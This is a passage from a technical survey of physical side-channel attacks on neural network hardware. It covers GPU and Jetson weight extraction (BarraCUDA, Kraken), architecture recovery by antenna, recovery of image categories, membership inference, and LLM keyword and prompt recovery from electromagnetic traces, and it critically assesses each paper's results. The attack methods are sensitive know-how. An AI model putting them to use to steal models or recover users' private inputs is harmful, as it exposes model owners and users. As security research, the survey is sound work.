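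The layer in the earlier example has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, and each accounts for about 0.003% of its multiplications. Suppose the attacker guesses one weight and predicts its effect on the energy of the whole layer. If all the weights contribute equally and independently to the variation, even a correct guess gives a prediction whose correlation with the measured energy is only about 1/√36,864, or 0.005. The number of traces needed rises with the inverse square of the correlation. Batina and colleagues used 50,000 traces at a correlation of 0.1, so the same attack here would need nearly 20 million. At one second each, recording them would take about seven months for one layer, before allowing for sensor errors or interference from other programs on the machine.

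PLATYPUS extracted exact values from slow power readings, so the sampling rate alone doesn't rule out recovering a neural network's exact weights. But Lipp and colleagues could repeat one encryption throughout each reading and guess the key one byte at a time. An attacker can repeatedly send the same image to a neural network, but each run still mixes the effects of all the weights.

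## Magnetic fields of graphics processors, 2021 to 2026

A magnetic probe beside a chip can take billions of samples a second, so an observer can examine the brief moment in which the chip handles one weight. A power reading taken once a millisecond, by contrast, mixes the effects of every weight in a layer. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers used such probes, along with cheaper sensors and antennas, on graphics processors (GPUs). Robots often carry a small GPU, such as an NVIDIA Jetson module, to run their vision software.

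### Many calculations at once

A GPU is fast because it does many small calculations at the same time. Each sequence of calculations is a thread, and NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, on blocks of circuitry called streaming multiprocessors. On the Jetson modules, each multiprocessor can issue instructions to four warps, or 128 threads, per clock cycle. The Jetson Nano has one multiprocessor and the newer Jetson Orin Nano has eight. Because all these threads contribute to the same power draw, many people expected them to hide the signal from any single weight.

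Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, calculated how much parallel work it takes to defeat correlation power analysis. They simulated a row of identical units that all receive the same input, multiply it by different weights and add the products to running totals. The only noise came from the other units. On average, the correct weight matched the total power best with up to about 15 units, but with more units some wrong weight matched it better.

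Collecting more traces doesn't solve this problem. Random noise averages out, but the neighbouring units all work on the same input, so their power varies in ways that a wrong guess can also predict. On a real FPGA, which adds ordinary noise, the attack already failed at eight units, even with 100,000 traces.

This limit applies to an observer who measures the whole chip and predicts the activity of one unit. Brosch and colleagues conclude that larger chips require a probe close enough to single out a few units, but an observer can also predict the activity of several units together. Attacks on GPUs have used both methods, though the earliest successful ones recovered only the network's architecture, which doesn't require isolating individual weights.

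### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

When thousands of threads perform the same operation, they draw a large, easily measured current. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, measured it with a $3 magnetic sensor that sat within millimetres of a desktop GPU's power cable and took 47,000 samples a second. A GPU finishes each step of a network, such as a convolution or an activation function, before it starts the next, and the current drops sharply between steps. The signal depended on the type and size of each step, but not noticeably on the numbers being multiplied.

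The attacker sends the network one batch of inputs of a known size and records the signal. A recurrent network labels each sample with the step that produced it. Other networks then estimate the settings of each layer separately, so the results may contradict one another. To fix this, the attacker looks for whole numbers xᵢ that describe a working network and are as close as possible to the estimates xᵢ*, by minimising

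Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Each layer's output must fit the next layer's input, and the dimensions within each layer must also be consistent with each other. For a convolutional layer whose kernel moves one pixel at a time, the output width equals the input width + 2 × padding − kernel width + 1, where padding is the number of blank pixels added at each edge. Suppose the attacker estimates 32 for the input width, 32 for the output width, 5 for the kernel width and 1 for the padding. The formula gives an output width of 30, so at least one estimate is wrong. Changing the padding to 2 fixes this with a squared change of 1² = 1, while changing the kernel width to 3 fixes it with a squared change of 2² = 4. The attacker therefore chooses a padding of 2.

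On an NVIDIA Titan V, the labelling network identified 96.8% of samples correctly. Convolutions raised this average because they take the longest, so they supplied three quarters of the samples, and the network recognised 99.6% of them. It recognised only 56% of tanh samples and 51% of sigmoid samples. The attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The average across all 64 was 0.118 corrections per step, so the other 24 must have needed about 0.31 per step, or nearly one for every three steps. Estimates of individual convolutional settings were 96% to 97% accurate.

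Maia and colleagues then rebuilt seven well-known image networks from signals recorded on four GPU models and trained them on the original training data. Six of the seven came within 1.7 percentage points of the original's accuracy on every GPU. The seventh, AlexNet, scored 81.7% originally and 85.0% to 85.3% when rebuilt. Retraining an identical design shouldn't produce such a consistent gain, so the rebuilt AlexNet probably differed from the original. The attack doesn't recover any weights, so a thief would have to find training data.

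The labelling network was trained on variants of VGG and ResNet, so it may have recognised those families more easily. Four digit-recognition networks absent from its training data provide a better test. The researchers used the rebuilt versions of these networks to design misleading images, which fooled the originals in 80% to 99.9% of attempts. These rates were within six percentage points of those for an exact copy of each architecture.

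The attack also worked across two GTX 1080 cards in different computers, labelling 94.5% of samples correctly. When the training data came only from other models of GPU, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%, depending on how closely those models resembled the target.

As with DeepTheft, batch size is the main obstacle to attacking a robot that handles one camera frame at a time. For networks that classify full-sized photographs, the attacker typically sends 64 to 96 images at once to keep the GPU busy enough for a clear signal. Maia and colleagues suggest limiting inputs to a single image as a defence. A near-field probe does not need large batches. Running one image at a time on a Jetson Nano, Horváth and colleagues told 15 known network designs apart with 99% accuracy.

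### Weights from Jetson modules

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues went on to recover weights from both Jetson modules in *BarraCUDA* (2023), which they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture, owns an identical module to practise on and can open the target. They removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe between capacitors in the power supply. They sampled the signal 10 billion times a second and saw no leakage at rates below 5 billion. On the Jetson Nano, a 40-microsecond trace of the first layer contained 400,000 samples.

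The attack works because a GPU can't compute a whole convolution in one instruction. It multiplies a few numbers at a time and adds each result to a running total. If the attacker knows the total so far, s, and the next input, x, then each guess w for the next weight predicts a new total:

new total = s + w × x

The attacker tests the guesses with correlation power analysis, using the Hamming distance between the old and new totals. The best guess gives the starting total for the next weight. The researchers studied the machine code produced by TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks, to find the order of the additions. To find the right moment in the trace, they compared recordings from the practice module in which one weight was fixed with recordings in which that weight changed at random.

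They attacked a slightly modified EfficientNet-B0, an image network with about 5.3 million parameters (weights and biases).

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
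| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers reached | First two | First |
| Parameters listed as extracted | 9,564 | 316 |

The attack went further on the older module because of its number format. With 16-bit weights, each running total takes in one weight at a time, and the researchers had to test about 35,000 candidates between −5 and 5 for each one. With 8-bit weights, the GPU multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products in one instruction, so the attacker has to guess four weights together from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. The first layer avoided this problem because its input had only one channel, as in a black-and-white picture.

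An attacker who can set three of the four inputs to zero has to guess only one weight. Horvath and colleagues did this on a separate network with one fully connected layer of 512 neurons, and needed 300,000 traces on average. In a deeper layer, however, the inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the attacker would have to find images that produce zeros in the right places, or record many more traces and keep those where zeros occur by chance. The researchers proposed both methods but did not show that either works in practice.

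Increasing the batch from 1 image to 16 raised the number of threads in the first layer from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough. The extra threads mostly wait to run, so they lengthen the computation more than they add to the noise at any moment. Recording and aligning the traces took five days.

It's unclear how many of the 9,564 parameters the researchers recovered on the Jetson Nano. Their summary lists all of them, but the account of the experiment describes extracting one kernel from the first two layers, and the detailed results cover only a few weights. At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters would take 40 days of calculation if the work weren't split up, and they make up only about 0.2% of the network. The target weights were random rather than trained, though this should matter little to an attack that tests every candidate.

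### Predicting a whole group of threads

The *BarraCUDA* attack predicted the activity of one thread and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used the other threads too. It targeted Tensor Cores, circuits in newer GPUs that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction and that large language models rely on heavily. The researchers ran a two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They photographed the chip in infrared, which passes through silicon, to work out where to place a probe near the multiprocessors.

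One Tensor Core instruction in this network combines 16 rows of inputs with weights from eight kernels, which gives 128 results. Each weight affects 16 of them. The attacker can therefore predict the bit flips in all 16 and add the predictions together:

P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

HD is the Hamming distance between the old and new contents of each register. If all 128 results vary equally and independently, a correct prediction of one result has a correlation of at most √(1/128), or about 0.09, with the total. Predicting 16 results raises this maximum to √(16/128), or about 0.35. The correlation is four times as high, so the attack should need about one sixteenth as many traces.

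*Kraken* gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. *BarraCUDA* also averaged 300,000 on the Orin Nano, so the improvement was at most threefold. *Kraken* claims a larger improvement by comparing its average with the "millions of traces" in *BarraCUDA*, but that many were necessary only on the older Jetson Nano or for the hardest weights on the Orin Nano. The newer experiment also used a different probe and ran the chip at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz, so the figures do not show how much the new prediction method helped.

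A second improvement works because a convolution applies the same weight to many parts of an image. If a weight affects the trace at two moments, the attacker adds the predictions for both, squares the sum of the two readings, and tests how well the results match. Horvath and colleagues call this a higher-order attack. When it combined three moments, the attack identified a single weight after about 10,000 traces. A probe in one position picks up only some of the useful moments.

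The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, but only by setting three of every four relevant inputs to zero. Someone who has taken a robot apart could probably zero these inputs by replacing its camera feed with chosen images. In the deeper layers, the attacker would face the same problem as before, because the inputs come from the network itself.

### A language model from a metre away

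*Kraken* also includes an exploratory test on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, running on an RTX 4090 desktop card. The researchers placed an antenna 25 cm from the chip, then 100 cm away behind glass. A radio receiver tuned to 2,565 MHz, near the GPU's clock frequency, recorded the signal. Each token the model generated, usually a word or part of one, appeared as a separate section of the signal, so an observer could count the tokens. Larger batches made these sections longer.

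Recovering weights was much harder. Each result in the model's first layer combined eight weights, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them. That left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They recorded from 100 cm away and averaged 500 recordings for each of 4,000 inputs, or two million in total. They report results for one weight from each of three matrices. The correct value ranked first for one, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

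A random guess would reach the top 12 only about 0.2% of the time, so these results are good evidence that the signal contains information about the weights. But an attacker who chose the best candidate would have been wrong in two of the three cases. Without knowing the other seven weights, the attacker would also have to guess their combined contribution, which raises the number of possibilities for each weight to about 2⁴⁴. Horvath and colleagues say the attack isn't yet practical. They suggest a more realistic target would be a public model adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights, because the attacker would need to recover only those.

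The distance at which the far field begins is also uncertain. The researchers use the formula R = 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the radiating part and λ is the wavelength, about 12 cm at this frequency. Taking the 2.5 cm chip as the source gives a boundary of 1 cm, but they acknowledge that something else may be radiating. If the source were a 30 cm circuit board, the boundary would be 1.5 metres, and both antenna positions would be in the near field. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the signal would weaken over several metres.

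### Architecture from several metres

An attacker who wants only the architecture can work from further away, because identifying layers only requires telling which operation is running. The antenna in *Kraken* picked up much stronger radiation at the frequency of the GPU's memory than at its core clock, but the researchers needed the weaker core signal because they expected it to contain more information about individual weights.

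*Peering Inside the Black Box*, presented by Xiao, Feng and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes ModelSpy, an attack that recovers a network's complete architecture from a GPU's radiation several metres away, even through walls. Its best accuracy in reconstructing the layer structure was 97.6%, according to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*. If this figure is the chance of getting each layer right, and errors are independent, the attacker would recover every layer of a 50-layer network about 30% of the time.

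Xiao and colleagues worry that knowing a network's architecture makes it easier to design inputs that mislead it, and they mention autonomous driving as one application at risk. The main practical barrier to the Jetson attacks is the need to open the machine, which an attacker working from several metres away does not have to do. If the target were a moving robot, though, the antenna would have to work despite changing distances and radio noise from the motor drivers.

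The table compares these attacks by what they recovered, how close the observer had to be and what the observer had to know beforehand.

| Attack | What it recovered | Distance | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues, desktop GPUs | Architecture, with the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 networks | Millimetres from the power cable | Input size; training recordings, ideally from the same GPU model and software |
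| Horváth and colleagues, Jetson Nano | Which of 15 known designs was running | Just above the chip | The list of designs; recordings from an identical device |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | 16-bit weights and biases in the first two layers | Beside the chip, with the heatsink removed | Architecture; inputs; an identical device |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit weights in the first layer | Beside the chip, with the heatsink removed | Architecture; inputs; an identical device |
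| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network | At the chip | Architecture; ability to set inputs to zero |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, RTX 4090 | Number of generated tokens; one of three tested weights ranked first | 100 cm, through glass | For the weights: architecture, inputs and seven of every eight weights |
| Xiao and colleagues, GPUs | Architecture, with up to 97.6% accuracy for the layer structure | Several metres, even through walls | No prior knowledge of the target's architecture |

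## Recovering private inputs, training data and generated text, 2025 to 2026

The attacks on graphics processors targeted the maker's network, but the same emissions also depend on the user's input, such as a face, a medical scan or a question. Inputs are harder to recover than weights, because an attacker can't average thousands of traces of a private picture that passes through the chip only once. Most of the attacks below are therefore profiled, meaning that the attacker first trains a classifier on labelled traces.

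The idea goes back to *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018), which rebuilt images of handwritten digits from the power consumption of an FPGA accelerator, with up to 89% recognition accuracy.

### Recovering the category of a picture

Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that an attacker seldom needs to recover the whole input. Someone who wants to know whether a patient has a certain disease, for example, doesn't need every pixel of the scan. The paper's attack, ScaAR, recovers only the category of the input, such as "dog".

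They tested it on a ZCU104, an FPGA board running an accelerator whose design is confidential, and on a Raspberry Pi 3 B with its ordinary operating system. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's weights or how its circuits work. A near-field probe picked up the signal near capacitors on each board, and an oscilloscope recorded it at 2.5 billion samples per second. For digits and small photographs (CIFAR-10), they recorded one trace for each of 10,000 pictures, used 90% of the traces to develop a small convolutional network, and tested it on the rest. With ten categories, guessing would score 10%.

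| Board | Network under attack | Pictures | Network's own accuracy | Category recovered from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | Multilayer perceptron | Digits | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| ZCU104 | CNN3, a small convolutional network | Digits | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | Digits | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | Small photographs | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| ZCU104 | SqueezeNet | Larger photographs | 58.1% | 64.5% |
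| Raspberry Pi 3 B | LeNet5 | Small photographs | 72.4% | 96.3% |

The Raspberry Pi result is the highest and the hardest to explain. LeNet5 classifies only 72.4% of these photographs correctly, yet the attacker identifies the category 96.3% of the time from a noisy recording of LeNet5. A recording can contain details missing from the network's answer, because the first layer processes the whole picture. But the attacker's classifier would also score well if the researchers had recorded the categories one after another while the board slowly warmed up. They don't report the recording order.

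They ran a control on the FPGA that makes this kind of error less likely. The attack failed when they replaced the trained CNN3 with an untrained one, so the classifier was probably not relying on a quirk of the recording session. They report no such control for the Raspberry Pi. In another FPGA test, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0% after they took down the measuring equipment and set it up again.

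Liu and colleagues' term for the attack, "implementation-agnostic", fits the method, but an attacker has to train a new classifier for each design. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) used open-source software to build circuits for one image network on the same model of FPGA board. With the software's default choices, they recovered the category 40% of the time, or 44% after aligning the traces. They then built four versions from different kinds of circuit block. A classifier trained on one version scored around 10% on the others, which is no better than guessing, and about 15% at best.

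Some researchers still try to recover the input image itself. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. They combined profiling with a generative network, which learns to produce images like those in its training data. Such a network can produce a realistic face that doesn't match the person in front of the camera, so a realistic image isn't enough to show that the attack can identify someone.

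### Who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether a network was trained on it. If all the training scans came from people with one disease, learning that a patient's scan was among them reveals the patient's diagnosis. Networks tend to be more accurate and more confident on their training examples than on new ones, and attackers usually look for this difference in the output.

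Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, tested whether a microcontroller's power trace reveals if an input was in the network's training data. They used a 32-bit STM32F3 running at 72 MHz and an 8-bit XMEGA at 32 MHz. In the main tests, each network was trained on 2,000 images of 16 × 16 pixels.

The attacker knew the target's architecture and had similar data, which was enough to train four substitute networks. The attacker ran these on an identical chip, using pictures from their training data and new ones. This produced 16,000 labelled traces, each averaged over five runs. The attacker trained a classifier to distinguish traces of training pictures from traces of new ones, then applied it to traces from the target.

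The score, called AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random training picture above a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows the results for fully connected networks on the STM32F3. For comparison, it also includes two attacks that use the network's output.

| Pictures | Network's accuracy on training pictures | Network's accuracy on new pictures | AUC from output probabilities | AUC from output label | AUC from power trace |
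|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 100% | 92% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 99.9% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Photographs (CINIC-10) | 94% | 19% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Across both chips and both types of network, the power attack beat the label-only attack in 11 of 16 comparisons but never beat the attack that used all the output probabilities. The power trace is a good substitute for the output when an attacker can't see it. Sanjaya and Mishra didn't test the two together, so the trace may add nothing if the attacker already has the output.

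The best score also depends on a network that had mostly memorised its training data. The CINIC-10 network recognised 94% of its training pictures and 19% of new ones, so an attacker who sees its answers can guess that every correctly recognised picture was in the training set. That rule alone scores 0.87. When Sanjaya and Mishra kept only correctly recognised pictures, the power attack's score fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Networks that generalise better reveal less. Increasing the digit network's training set from 200 pictures to 5,000 lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.57.

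To be sure about a particular person, an attacker needs few false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1% of new pictures, the power attack on the STM32F3 found 20% of the training pictures for the CINIC-10 network, but only 1.4% for the digit network, where guessing would find 1%. The attacker must also be able to connect a probe, choose the input and know the record's true category.

### How a language model produces a token

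A language model handles text as tokens and answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, stores intermediate results and produces the first token of its reply. During decoding, it uses the stored results to produce the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each new token into the next step. On an oscilloscope, a five-token reply appears as one long burst for prefill and four shorter ones for decoding.

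Every step ends with the same calculation. The layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers called the final hidden state, h. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, contains a score for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to choose the next token. In Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B, h has 2,048 numbers and W has 128,256 rows, so scoring the vocabulary once takes about 263 million multiplications.

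Meta has published W. An attacker who can estimate h from a trace can therefore do the same multiplication and rank every token, including words that never appeared in the training traces. Suppose h had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the vocabulary had three words:

| Word | Row of W | Score with the true h (2, 1) | Score with an estimated h (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | 2, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| doctor | 2, 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
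| guitar | −1, 2 | 0 | −4 |

The attacker got the second number wrong, so the estimate now ranks "doctor", another medical word, above the correct word, "clinic".

Liu and colleagues had already run a pilot test for this kind of leakage, using Qwen2-0.5B, another small language model, on a Raspberry Pi 5 slowed to 300 MHz. The t-test from the standard leakage assessment (TVLA) distinguished traces of the model processing the token "H" from traces of it processing "Sad". The researchers didn't try to identify an unknown token.

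### Fifty keywords on a Raspberry Pi

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, went beyond detecting a difference and identified the word the model generated. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, with a near-field probe on the underside of the board, opposite the processor. They chose 50 keywords related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". Each prompt told the model to say only "hello" followed by one keyword, so the keyword was always the second token of the reply.

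The researchers recorded 2,415 traces for each keyword, or 120,750 in total. They kept only the part in which the processor multiplied W by h to produce the keyword. This took about 22.5 milliseconds and filled 11.25 million samples, so each sample covered about 23 multiplications on average. The attacker doesn't need to isolate individual multiplications, because each secret number in h is used in 128,256 of them within a single trace.

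Neural networks that worked directly on the samples identified the keyword 5% to 7% of the time, against 2% for guessing. The researchers then converted each trace into a spectrogram, a picture that shows the strength of each frequency over time. They further trained ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs, on these pictures. It identified the keyword in 97.2% of 18,113 test traces. Most of the useful signal lay below 150 MHz, in the middle third of the calculation.

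They also trained a second network to estimate h, multiplied the estimate by W and ranked all 128,256 tokens. The right keyword came first 94.3% of the time. This approach needed far more training data:

| Training traces per keyword | Choosing among 50 keywords | Estimating h and ranking all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
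| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

Ranking the full vocabulary makes the 94.3% look more general than it is. The prompt always had the same wording apart from the keyword, so each keyword always produced exactly the same list of numbers, h. The second network had only 50 of these lists to learn and could score well by distinguishing between them.

### Words outside the list

A better test of the second network is a word it has never seen. Alhalawani and colleagues left 25 words out of the training data, and at first the right token had a median rank of 1,327. The network was mostly learning what the hidden states for different words had in common. Subtracting the average hidden state before training improved the median rank to 443. Training the network to score the right token above every other token in the vocabulary then improved it to 54. The right token was in the top 100 in 67% of cases, compared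 with less than 0.1% for a random ranking.

It was never among the top five, so an attacker who took the best guess would have been wrong every time. The median of 54 could also arise without any information from the trace. The last stage of training rewarded the network for ranking its 50 training words highly. If it puts those words first whatever the trace contains, and related words next, an unseen medical word would rank just below 50th. Alhalawani and colleagues don't report how well a ranking that ignored the trace would have done, so it's unclear how much of the 67% comes from the trace and how much from the choice of words.

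The classifier for 50 keywords may still reveal the subject of a conversation. It assigns every trace to one of its keywords, but its confidence was usually higher for unfamiliar medical words than for unfamiliar ordinary ones. An observer could suspect that someone was asking about their health without identifying any words.

### From the hidden state back to the prompt

The hidden state, h, depends on the whole text so far, so it also contains information about the prompt. To recover the prompt, Alhalawani and colleagues ran about 2.7 million prompts through the public model in software and recorded the h that each produced. They trained another language model to turn h back into a prompt, then gave it estimates of h from the electromagnetic traces.

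The attack recovered the meaning of the prompts but not their exact wording. For example, when the prompt asked for "hello pregnancy", the attack returned a request to repeat "hello pregnancy" verbatim. The recovered text contained the exact keyword for 88.7% of 1,024 prompts. The average cosine similarity, which measures closeness in meaning and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.82. Some errors cut a word short ("influen" for "influenza"), and others replaced it ("sleep" for "sadness").

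These prompts made the task much easier than real ones would. They all contained the same instruction and differed only in the keyword, which was also the token the model was about to produce. Someone who asks whether a lump is likely to be cancer doesn't include the answer. A more informative test would use prompts on many subjects, with replies that don't repeat the prompt.

### What free text and a moving robot would add

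All the keyword results come from controlled recordings. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz. In normal use, changes in clock speed would stretch or compress the trace and shift the frequencies in the spectrogram. They also used a signal from a pin on the board to mark the calculation in every trace, including the test traces. They say an attacker could find the calculation by matching patterns instead, which is plausible because the model's 16 layers are visible in the trace, but they didn't test this. They drew the training and test traces from the same set of recordings and report no test on a second board.

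Recovering ordinary text would also mean distinguishing far more than 50 words. Collecting 500 traces for each of 10,000 common words would take 5 million traces, about 41 times as many as the researchers recorded. The same word also produces a different hidden state, h, in a different sentence. Alhalawani and colleagues compared hidden states from 17 prompt templates and found that the word mattered more than the template. The average similarity was 0.82 for the same word in different templates and 0.71 for different words in the same template. But these figures come from the hidden states, not the traces, and the researchers give no accuracy for traces from the other templates.

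Other researchers have used software to recover whole replies from language models on local computers. The attack in *I Know What You Said* (2025) monitors the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. When a model looks up the numbers for a token, it leaves a pattern in the cache that reveals which token it was. The recovered replies were 94.8% similar to the originals, measured by how many characters would have to change to make them match. To reconstruct the prompts, the researchers trained a language model to put shuffled tokens in a sensible order. A similar model might help choose among the 100 candidates that an electromagnetic trace yields for each word, but Alhalawani and colleagues didn't try this.

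On a moving robot, the probe would have to travel with the computer and stay in position against the board. The processor would probably be handling camera images and motor commands while it generated text. Liu and colleagues ran only one task at a time and expected simultaneous tasks to make an attack much harder. Some of the radio noise from the motor drivers would also fall below 150 MHz, where the keyword attack found most of its signal. Neither group tested a robot, so their results don't show whether an observer could recover even one keyword from one.

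## Why recovering a whole model is harder than early attacks suggested

An attacker who wants to copy a network, rather than only read what passes through it, needs its weights. The attacks that recovered weights either covered small networks on slow microcontrollers or stopped after the first layer or two on graphics processors. They treated each weight as a fixed secret, like a byte of a cipher's key, that the attacker guesses and tests against the traces before moving on to the next. On that view, an attacker can recover the remaining layers by repeating the same steps, and in 2018 Batina and colleagues already claimed "full reverse engineering" of a network's parameters.

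*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the comparison with ciphers holds for a complete, trained network. Three of its eight authors also worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, the attacks on Jetson modules, so the doubts come partly from people who have made such attacks work.

### An attack with perfect measurements

The researchers simulated the attack instead of measuring a chip. They ran a network in software and recorded the running total before and after adding each weight's contribution. The simulated trace contains either the Hamming weight of the new total or the Hamming distance between the old and new totals. The attacker sees these values exactly and uses correlation power analysis to recover the weights in the order the network uses them, so each guess builds on the previous ones, as in the earlier attacks.

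This attacker has noiseless, perfectly aligned traces, with no other threads running. The attacker also knows the architecture and doesn't have to recover the settings of the normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers. If the attack fails even under these conditions, better equipment won't make it work.

Against AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data, the same noise-free attack recovers the whole key from fewer than ten traces. The number of 1-bits in a random byte carries about 2.5 bits of information, and a key byte holds 8 bits, so by a rough calculation four traces are almost enough. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values, or 15 bits, and the number of flips in a 16-bit register carries about 3 bits. If weights behaved like keys, about five traces would be enough.

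The main target was a publicly available network with eight layers and about 550,000 weights. It sorts small photographs into ten categories with 84.45% accuracy. Even 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to recover all its weights exactly.

### Less variation in deeper layers

Correlation power analysis needs inputs that vary enough. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 3 or 5, and the input is always 0 or 1. The possible products are 0 and 3 for the first candidate and 0 and 5 for the second. Both 3 (binary 11) and 5 (binary 101) contain two 1-bits, so the power predictions are identical and collecting more traces doesn't help. An input of 3 would separate the candidates, because 9 has two 1-bits and 15 has four.

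The attacker can choose varied inputs for the first layer, but the inputs to deeper layers are whatever the earlier layers produce. A cipher scrambles its data until they look random, whereas a network that classifies pictures discards most of what distinguishes one picture from another. ReLU also produces many zeros. If an input is 0 in every trace, the weight it is multiplied by has no effect on the running total and can't be recovered.

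Earlier researchers often attacked networks with random weights and fed them random inputs, as in tests of ciphers. Qaiss and colleagues found that both choices matter. When they gave the eight-layer design random weights between −5 and 5, the range used in *BarraCUDA*, the outputs grew until they exceeded the largest number the format can hold. With the much smaller random weights that networks usually start training with, the outputs shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack, using 10,000 traces, got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onward, whereas it got much further into the trained network.

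Realistic pictures also worked better than random pixels in nearly every layer, probably because they produce more varied values deep in the network. In convolutional layers, which reuse each weight across the picture, the attacker can choose the position where the inputs vary most. With 40,000 traces, the attack produced a working copy of VGG-11, a well-known image network with 11 layers, only with this change.

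### Weights that rounding makes identical

Even varied inputs may not separate two weights, because the chip rounds its results. The simulated networks used half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format with 10 bits for the fraction. The numbers it can represent are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.0078125 apart between 8 and 16.

Suppose the running total is 8 and the next input is 1. Weights of 0.001 and 0.003 should give 8.001 and 8.003, but the format can't represent either number. Both round to 8 and no bits flip, so an attacker can't tell the two weights apart from that trace. An input of 2 could distinguish them, because 8.002 still rounds to 8 but 8.006 rounds to 8.0078125.

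Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with the next representable values above and below it. Rounding in the multiplication alone gave them the same result for about 25% of inputs, averaged over all weights. After the chip added the product to the previous total, the results matched for about 50% of inputs for the second weight in a kernel, and the share approached 100% for later weights.

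The problem gets worse because the total tends to grow while each product stays about the same size. If the products are positive as often as negative, the sum of 1,000 of them is typically about 32 (√1,000) times as large as one product. The gaps between representable totals are then roughly 32 times as wide as the change from switching to a neighbouring weight. The two weights therefore give different totals in only about one trace in 32, and a little noise can hide that difference.

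Other errors are larger but easier to correct. If a kernel's inputs are all zero or positive, as they are after ReLU, reversing the sign of all its weights barely changes the predictions. In the last layer, this error makes the copy consistently wrong about one category, so the attacker can find it with a few labelled pictures and flip the signs back. In earlier layers, a reversed kernel makes the next layer's predictions fit the traces badly.

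The first weight in each kernel is also easy to confuse with its double or its half, because the running total starts at zero and doubling or halving the weight changes only the exponent of the product. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in real measurements of a microcontroller. The attack recovered one 32-bit weight, 1.43, exactly. In one series of traces, the true weight ranked above its 1,024 nearest neighbours after 7 traces, but a value 256 times too small ranked first until the attack had used 446 traces. In 99 of 100 attempts, though, 171 traces were enough.

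The result is more precise than most earlier ones, but the target was favourable. It was the first weight in the network, so the attacker chose its input and the chip had no previous total to round. The researchers also recorded 50,000 practice traces on the same board. They didn't test deeper layers.

### How the number of traces grows

The table shows what the noise-free attacker recovered using the Hamming distance. With the Hamming weight, the eight-layer network took 20,000 traces instead of 5,000, because more candidates gave the same count.

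| Target | Layers | Secret values | Goal | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 key bytes | Exact key | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | Equally accurate copy | 5,000 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | Exact weights | More than 150,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | Equally accurate copy | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | Equally accurate copy | More than 200,000 |

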